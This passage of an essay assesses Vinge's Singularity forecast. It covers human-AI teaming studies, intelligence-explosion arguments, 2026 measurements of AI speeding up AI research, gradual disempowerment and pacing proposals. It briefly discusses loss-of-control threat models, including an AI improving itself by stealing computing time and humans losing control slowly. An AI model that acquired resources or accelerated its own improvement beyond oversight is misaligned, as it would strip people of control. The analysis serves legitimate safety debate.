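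If that is right, the largest improvement in human thinking so far needed no further change in the brain. But the same researchers attribute it partly to a growing working memory, which sounds like a change in the brain. Later evidence also suggests the shift was less abrupt. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues measured fossil skulls and concluded that the brain reached its modern rounded shape gradually, some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Archaeologists have also found shell beads in Morocco that are more than 140,000 years old. Culture and biology probably changed together over a very long time, so this precedent is better evidence for a slow revolution than for one with unchanged brains.

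### The rise in IQ scores

Rising IQ scores are a more recent precedent. People kept answering more questions correctly on IQ tests, so test makers have had to keep making the average score of 100 harder to reach. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade since 1909. Whole countries therefore seem to have gained about 28 points in a century without selecting anyone, about as much as the group in the earlier example of embryo selection gained in the same time.

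Taken literally, this means that an average person today would have had an IQ of 128 by the standards of a century ago, a level that only about one person in 32 then reached. Flynn thought that scores had risen because schools and modern work taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, not because people had become so much more intelligent than their great-grandparents. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a modern child would say that both are mammals. Scores also rose about twice as fast on abstract puzzles as on tests of acquired knowledge, which fits his explanation. Better nutrition and health probably helped too.

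More schooling raises IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year adds between 1 and 5 points. But a person can spend only so many years at school, and the rise in average scores has already stopped or reversed in some countries. In Norway, the scores of young men called up for military service rose until those born around 1975 and then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall among brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't be the main explanation. Between 2006 and 2018, average scores on an online test taken by nearly 400,000 American adults fell for verbal reasoning and visual patterns but rose for mentally rotating shapes.

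The twentieth century therefore provides evidence that a changed environment can greatly alter how a whole population thinks, but little evidence of a feedback loop, because higher scores did not keep producing further gains.

### What happened to Vinge's teams?

In 1993 Vinge proposed several projects that would combine people and computers. One of them, computer access away from a desk, has succeeded, since billions of people now carry smartphones. His proposals for chess, group software and the internet have had more mixed results.

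Vinge wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to see whether a person could use a strong chess program to get "something even better". Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, tried this in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov. They drew 3–3 with computers, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without them a month earlier. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process (quoted in Bridgford, 2026, *AI in Chess*). Also in 2005, the correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the world's most powerful chess computer.

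The advantage did not last, and Bridgford says the period of human-machine teams ended around 2014. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and have days to think about each move. A user in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that started in 2022. The same user found only one win in a qualifying event two years later, and it came after the loser played a bad move that was not among the program's top five suggestions.

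The draws alone don't prove that the people contribute nothing. Perfect chess may well be a draw, and then even a brilliant contribution could not beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player's account of his own games, describes a new twelfth move, inspired by a person, that he prepared before a game against the Russian correspondence champion. But people can now improve very little on the machine's play, and they can still make it worse.

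Vinge proposed group software that would treat a team as a "combination organism". It would keep members' attention on the task and separate their expertise from their egos. Shared documents and programmers' tools now let thousands of people work on one product, and in the forecasting tournament, volunteers in online teams predicted better than those who worked alone. Separating expertise from ego has been harder. Distance also seems to hinder teams. In 2023 Yiling Lin and colleagues compared the teams behind 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents, and found that those whose members worked in different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs.

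Vinge had the highest hopes for the internet. He thought that computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups where people answered one another's technical questions. Two later experiments show what such a network can do. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game against Kasparov online, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a hard theorem in combinatorics. Within six weeks, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments and found a proof.

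Neither network came close to causing the Singularity, and both relied heavily on a few strong contributors to organize everyone else's ideas. Activity on Stack Overflow, the website that succeeded Usenet's technical groups as a place for programmers to ask each other questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Many programmers were instead asking ChatGPT, which had been trained on earlier human answers.

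### Do people and AI work better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone first pooled experiments on this question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

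Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 SDs, so the average assisted person outscored about 70 per cent of unassisted people. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 SDs worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier one in an almost entirely different set of studies.

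A team does better than its best member only when its members make different mistakes and know whom to trust. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in spotting fake hotel reviews. AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. The people knew more about birds, so they could better judge when to take the AI's advice.

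*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, people and AI working together scored 0.46 SDs higher than the person alone when the person was the better partner, but 0.54 SDs lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will become the better partner on more tasks.

People can also lose accuracy when they agree with the AI. The MIT press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire) reports that advice can do harm if people don't realize that it repeats what they already know. Suppose a doctor is 80 per cent sure of a diagnosis from an X-ray, and an AI is also 80 per cent sure. If their evidence was independent, and the diagnosis was as likely as not at first, the doctor should now be about 94 per cent sure. If both relied on the same shadow in the image, she should still be only 80 per cent sure.

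People may be able to learn such skills. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included experiments in which participants saw the right answer after each decision. With both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the human–AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by about 0.30 SDs, though the uncertainty range included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse by 0.31 SDs. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. A press release from idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), adds that nobody yet knows whether the result holds for generative AI.

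People and AI may do better by dividing the work than by deciding everything jointly. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. For some purposes, a human partner may be preferable to AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that Penn State researchers gave brainstorming and creative writing tasks to 68 pairs of people and to 72 people who each worked with AI. Those with AI produced more, but the human pairs tended to be more creative, and that advantage grew as they kept working together.

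### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists may matter most to a Cognitive Revolution, because their discoveries could improve everyone else's methods. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do about 18 per cent more work. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so the true figure may be lower.

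According to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu, nearly half of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output and a drift towards safer questions. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that AI was helping less in the laboratory. Suppose a group can test eight ideas a year. If AI increases its ideas from ten to twenty, the group will still test eight, so it will make more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better ones.

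AI may be able to help with that choice. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave a problem to the company's Co-Scientist system in 2024. His team had spent most of a decade working out how certain genetic elements spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. Within two days, the system offered five explanations and ranked his unpublished answer first. This is a little less surprising given that the team had published part of the mechanism in 2023. Even so, having that ranking at the start might have saved the team years of following the wrong leads, though they would still have had to confirm the answer by experiment.

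For now, scientists who use AI still do part of the thinking themselves. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When the scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of AI's answers, more often when the request needed greater expertise.

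### Would it still be a revolution of human minds?

If machines keep improving, people could end up like the correspondence chess players, able to spoil the machine's work but rarely to improve it. The world might then contain far more intelligence, but this would not be a Cognitive Revolution, because the growth would have come from AI and not from people becoming better thinkers.

People might even get worse at their own part. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some volunteers an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had had the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, against 77 per cent for those who had not. Volunteers who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved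 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. These volunteers chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand. A quarter of an hour of fractions is also very different from years of education. Still, the result suggests that people can do better with a machine while getting worse at working without one.

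One reply is that the combined system is what counts. Engelbart never proposed to improve the brain itself, and most people would agree that a mathematician who needs pencil and paper is still doing mathematics. Meyer, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, points out that institutions have long outperformed their members, and that a Sumerian grain accountant did not need to understand the economy he helped run. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea of computers as a "neo-neocortex" that would supply processing power, while the biological part supplied desires and goals.

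This reply holds as long as the person and the tool both do some of the thinking, which is easy to check by removing each in turn. A pencil does no mathematics on its own, but a chess program plays just as well without its owner. Supplying the goals doesn't make the person cleverer either. A client and an architect can together design a far better house than the client could alone, but deciding what kind of house to live in doesn't make the client an architect. Such a partnership might still pass a test for superhuman intelligence, if one accepts that a network can count as a mind, but the people in it would have gained a very capable tool without becoming more intelligent themselves.

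People will probably keep a real share of the thinking for longer in some fields than in others. In chess, human-machine teams had their best years between 1998 and about 2014, close to the 15 years that Licklider allowed for human-computer symbiosis. Chess is an unusually easy game for machines to take over, because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times a day. A biologist has to decide which question is worth several years of work and wait for cells to grow, so her partnership with machines could last longer, at least until AI can plan and run the experiments as well.

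## Can artificial intelligence arrive without a hard take-off?

People and AI may share research for some time, but once AI can plan and run experiments itself, the pace will depend mainly on how fast AI can improve AI. Many people expect this to cause a hard take-off. So far AI has improved over years, and measurements from 2026 suggest that it is now speeding up its own development, but far too little for a take-off within days. A slower take-off would give people more time to respond, but they could still lose control.

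### The case for an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully in 2010. In his version, AI would keep designing better AI until it produced a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

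His evidence was that small differences in ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person in his place would have designed nothing important.

Proportional growth in intelligence doesn't by itself make a take-off fast. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. That would take a human lifetime if each generation took a year, or about ten weeks if each took a day. But if each generation also works 10 per cent faster than the one before, the total time can't exceed 11 times the length of the first generation, however many follow. The explosion would then be over within 11 days if the first generation took a day, or within 11 years if it took a year.

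Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor to show how much the length of each step matters. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 experiment, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others. The reaction doubled only every two minutes, because it relied on a small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons had reached 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, like Fermi's reactor. One that rewrote its own software, or bought or stole time on existing computers, could improve far more quickly.

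Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect high returns from "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to make. People could not enlarge or speed up their brains, as an AI could, yet they went on to invent farming, science and computers. Unlike uranium, an intelligent system would also look for ways around an obstacle.

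The comparison with evolution is good evidence against a barrier just above the human level, but weak evidence about speed, since those steps took hundreds of thousands of years or more and natural selection works very differently from engineering. Yudkowsky himself described two milder possibilities. In a "fizzle", each improvement leads to less than one more, and life goes on much as before. In a "combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, each improvement leads to slightly more than one, and economic growth speeds up gradually enough that people have some chance of reacting.

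### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He points out that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

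Thorstad thinks that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary prediction that needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, which predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that date, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

He gives several reasons why AI might slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. A single step that nobody can speed up will delay the whole process. Chips face limits from heat, cost and the size of atoms. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.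 Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures.

This last reason depends on the choice of units. In chess, an extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against any given opponent by ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should say how to measure it.

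*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, responds to recent sceptics. Its mathematical model suggests that growth could accelerate even if ideas become harder to find, because better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers. This depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

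For linear programming, a common method of solving planning problems, one estimate gives *r* a 90 per cent range of 0.82 to 2.42. In the simplest version of such a model, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent longer than the last at the low end of that range. At the high end, each takes a third less time than the last, so an infinite series of doublings would take only three times as long as the first. The existing data are therefore compatible with both slowing progress and an intelligence explosion.

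A commenter on an online summary of the paper objected that identical AI researchers would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of one talented engineer might still be better than new employees, since a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates. This argument is plausible for ten copies but much less so for a million.

He and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion: the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still, within a short time, change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. This seems the fairest reading of the dispute, since Thorstad shows that nobody has established that AI's intelligence would increase a thousandfold, but a smaller increase could still make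 AI dangerous.

### Why an early take-off might be softer

Vinge and others had based their predictions of human-level AI on steady improvements in hardware. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined what would happen if software were the harder part. They concluded that an early take-off would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

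Human-level AI needs both powerful enough hardware and the right software. If the software is ready as soon as the hardware is, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little spare capacity to run more copies or a faster version, so at first the take-off can go only as fast as the supply of chips grows. If the software comes later, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and whoever develops it will have enough spare computing power, known as a hardware overhang, to run many copies at once.

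Suppose affordable computing power doubles every two years. An AI that arrives as soon as the hardware is ready starts as a single copy. If it arrived ten years later, its makers could run 32 copies on the first day, and with a forty-year delay they could run about a million.

More researchers might not bring the software much sooner. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

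Companies now use nearly all the computing power they can buy, dividing it between training new models, running experiments and serving users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Chips that double in power every two years would supply only a 1.4-fold increase a year, so most of the growth has come from using more chips for longer. There is no large stock of idle chips that a new idea could suddenly put to use, which counts in favour of a soft take-off.

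Sandberg's assumption that the first AI would exist in only a few copies no longer holds, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Training on a token (a word or part of a word) takes about three times as much calculation as producing one. A computer that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce up to 60 trillion in the next 100. Someone talking eight hours a day produces roughly 100,000 tokens, so the computer could match the output of about six million such people. In practice computers produce text less efficiently than this, and talking isn't the same as doing research. But even at a tenth of that rate, the computer's owner would start with the equivalent of 600,000 such people.

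Better software can also let existing chips do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. A sudden tenfold cut would be much like having ten times as many chips. Nobody knows how many such improvements remain.

### The acceleration of 2026

The best evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help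 from AI.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

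In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, so to double the overall pace, researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress in methods varies with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy ideas run out sooner, Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

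A tenfold increase would require AI to help with nearly everything researchers do, because other work can limit the gain from faster coding. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has considered this possibility.

By the same square-root rule, this is far from a hard take-off. Suppose that going from human to far superhuman ability would have taken five years at the old pace. To do it in Vinge's hundred hours, AI would have to improve about 440 times as fast as at that pace, compared with twice as fast now. Without extra computing power, this would require about 190,000 times as much research labour, even if ideas did not become harder to find.

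The square-root rule is only an assumption. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test how far labour can replace computing power. Extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips in one of their models, but not in the other, which accounted for useful experiments getting larger as the best AI models do. If the second model is right, no amount of AI labour could produce a take-off within days without more chips.

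A second kind of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

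Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The earlier, slower fall in loss therefore comes from a period when OpenAI was improving its models mainly in other ways.

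The sudden fall may have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, along with computing power not yet used for pretraining. If so, the fall came from a small hardware overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described, and it should slow once OpenAI has used up the reserve.

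Other measures give conflicting evidence about how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that one, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have tried to explain why two broad capability indices stayed on trend when the loss did not. They suspect that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't measure.

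AI research has therefore sped up, probably with considerable help from AI, but all these measurements cover months or years. They can't rule out a sudden acceleration later, because hyperbolic growth looks gradual for most of its course. In an example of Bostrom's that Thorstad quotes, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to grow a thousandfold, then becomes infinite at 18 months, about three days later. Cotra's own simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would still be a take-off of months.

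### Losing control slowly

People could lose control of AI without any sudden event. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how this might happen even if AI improved only in small steps and no machine ever tried to seize power. They argued that governments, companies and culture serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run. A government needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to defend it, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

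AI could weaken those reasons. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of the US government's revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If machines did most of the work, the money would have to come from the machines' owners, and the government would lose little revenue by neglecting everyone else. Strikes would also no longer be much of a threat.

Each step might be sensible for whoever took it. For example, a company that kept its human managers after its rivals had replaced theirs might lose customers. Changes in one part of society could also speed up changes in another. Companies with few human workers could spend their profits lobbying for looser laws, which would let them replace still more people. Because no single step would look like a takeover, there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

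Pensioners suggest that people can keep their influence without working. Most do little paid work, but governments in democracies treat them rather well because they vote. However, pensioners can understand most of what their governments do, and they live among workers who expect to retire too. It is much less certain that a whole population without work could protect itself in the same way, especially if it relied on AI to explain what was happening.

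Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a more reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and people have to change their habits, workplaces and laws. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

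Caution slows adoption too, often for good reason. An American company sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported good results. Outside researchers checked it in 2021 and found that it had missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and think familiar safeguards such as audits and limits on access can keep AI under control.

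This argument is strong for hospitals and factories, but it applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it. AI could therefore become far more capable before most workplaces had changed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion without explosive economic growth. Slow adoption is also no objection to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which is itself slow. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether people will go on making the important decisions.

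### Is a soft take-off safer?

Vinge preferred a soft take-off because people would have a chance to plan for it. In his September 2005 talk, he said a hard take-off was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". He hoped that intelligence amplification and the internet would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and offer "safe counsel". Sandberg added that after a sudden breakthrough, whoever came first would gain so much that everyone would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Thorstad notes that a slow arrival also gives rivals time to compete, so a single project is less likely to dominate the world.

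These are good reasons, but ten years of competition would also keep rivals under pressure to cut corners and give more governments and criminals time to obtain dangerous systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of new weapons and of takeover by the people who control the best AI, both of which could happen without a hard take-off.

Even a take-off that lasted a decade could be too fast for human institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people would still need as long as they do now to think, argue and learn. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

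People could also slow the take-off on purpose. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits based on measures such as pretraining loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan supported shared measures but listed drawbacks of relying on loss, which does not account for reinforcement learning. Under such a limit, companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, and could use the wait to find better ways of training.

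That second problem could recreate the hardware overhang. At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give, methods improve threefold a year and available computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. If a limit held training back for two years, companies could then train their next model with the equivalent of about 180 times as much computing power. After a six-month limit, the increase would be less than fourfold. Several short pauses would therefore carry less risk of a sudden jump than one long pause, provided that companies used each one to make their models safer.

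## How long would each route take, and was Vinge's date right?

Vinge expected the first greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Only AI and networks of people and machines can still produce it by 2030. Children born through genetic methods would not grow up in time, and implants and brain emulation need inventions that are probably decades away. By December 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve before, but nobody had shown that it surpassed the most able people in most intellectual work. Four years of the forecast period remain, and Vinge will probably be right.

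### Six timetables

The times in this table are counted from December 2026. For genetics, a "first superhuman case" means one adult 7 SDs above the mean (an IQ of 205), which is probably just above the most intelligent person who has ever lived. M marks a measurement or established fact, F a published forecast, and G a guess, including any calculation based on guesses.

| Route | Still to invent | Shortest plausible time to a first superhuman case | From there to wide effect | Possible by 2030? |
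|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Nothing (M) | 125 years (G) | Several generations (G) | No |
| Iterated selection or editing | Mature eggs and sperm from human stem cells, or hundreds of safe edits (M) | 37 years (F for the first step, G for the rest) | At least 25 years (G) | No |
| Adult enhancement and implants | Perhaps a million safe connections to the brain (G) | 20 to 70 years (G) | About 40 years (G, from cochlear implants) | Very unlikely |
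| Emulation | Cheap maps of large brains, and models of how neurons change (M) | 26 to 70 years (G) | Days to years (G) | Very unlikely |
| Human-machine networks | Nothing, except a test for when a network is a mind (M) | Already here, if a team counts as one mind (G) | Decades (G) | Yes, on that condition |
| AI | Reliable ability across most intellectual work (M) | About a year (F) | Years to decades (F) | Yes |

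Embryo selection already works, but the gains are small. In the earlier example, a group's average IQ rises by 7 points every 25 years, so it reaches 135 after 125 years. If the group has a million members, its cleverest member should then have an IQ of about 208. A gain of 7 points requires about ten embryos, and according to *Superbabies*, a typical IVF cycle produces about five. With five, the gain falls to about 5.5 points and the group needs another generation.

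Iterated selection depends on growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, and researchers made progress on both in 2026. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how the American company turned blood cells into stem cells and then into miniature ovaries containing early eggs, which it can't yet grow to maturity. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that human cells transplanted into mice at the University of Pennsylvania reached an early stage of sperm production. Some began meiosis, the cell division that sperm require, but none matured.

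In 2025 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi estimated that his team was about seven years from viable human sperm, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab*. If he is right, and eggs are ready by then too, laboratories could start selecting embryos in 2032. Ten six-month rounds would take until 2037, and the child would be born in 2038 and turn 25 in 2063. This schedule leaves no time for safety trials. It also requires a gain of 105 IQ points for a child of average parents, which is close to the upper limit of 130 that Shulman and Bostrom gave for ten rounds.

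Gene editing in adults would probably fall short, since even Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a rise in IQ from 145 to 190. Implants have no known ceiling, but he thinks they would need about a million connections, roughly a thousand times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. Reaching that number would require ten doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Ten doublings would take 70 years at that rate, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. If a few thousand connections are enough, as one of his critics guessed, the wait could be much shorter.

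Even a successful implant would spread slowly, because a surgeon has to operate on each person. US regulators approved the first cochlear implant, which restores some hearing, in 1984, and surgeons had fitted about a million worldwide by 2022.

The cost of mapping a brain gives a rough timetable for emulation. It fell from $16,500 per neuron for the worm, whose map appeared in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on fish, halving about every five years. Cutting the cost of mapping a human brain from $8.6 trillion to $1 billion would take 13 more halvings, or about 70 years at that pace. If the cost halved every two years, it would take 26 years. The map would still lack much of what an emulation needs.

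### A child selected in 2027

Suppose a couple choose an embryo early in 2027 and the child is born that year. She starts school in about 2032, after Vinge's window has closed. She turns 18 in 2045. In 2052 she turns 25, the age at which a gifted scientist might finish a doctorate.

A better genetic score could make a child more intelligent, but she would still take just as long to grow up. The same is true of gene editing. Iterated selection skips the childhoods of the intermediate generations, but the last generation still has to grow up.

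Anyone who will be 25 by the end of 2030, when Vinge's window closes, was born by the end of 2005. Researchers published some of the first genome-wide association studies that year, and nobody had a useful genetic score for intelligence. The first baby known to have come from an embryo chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020 and will be ten in 2030. Her parents were trying to avoid disease. Genetic selection for intelligence therefore came too late to produce 25-year-olds within Vinge's window.

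### What AI has done that people had not

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called it an "incredible accomplishment".

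On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, "likely more than all the Lean code ever written by a human", according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). A day later, after several independently written programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

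These results came much sooner than most experts had expected. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a survey by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040, but AI did so twice within about a year.

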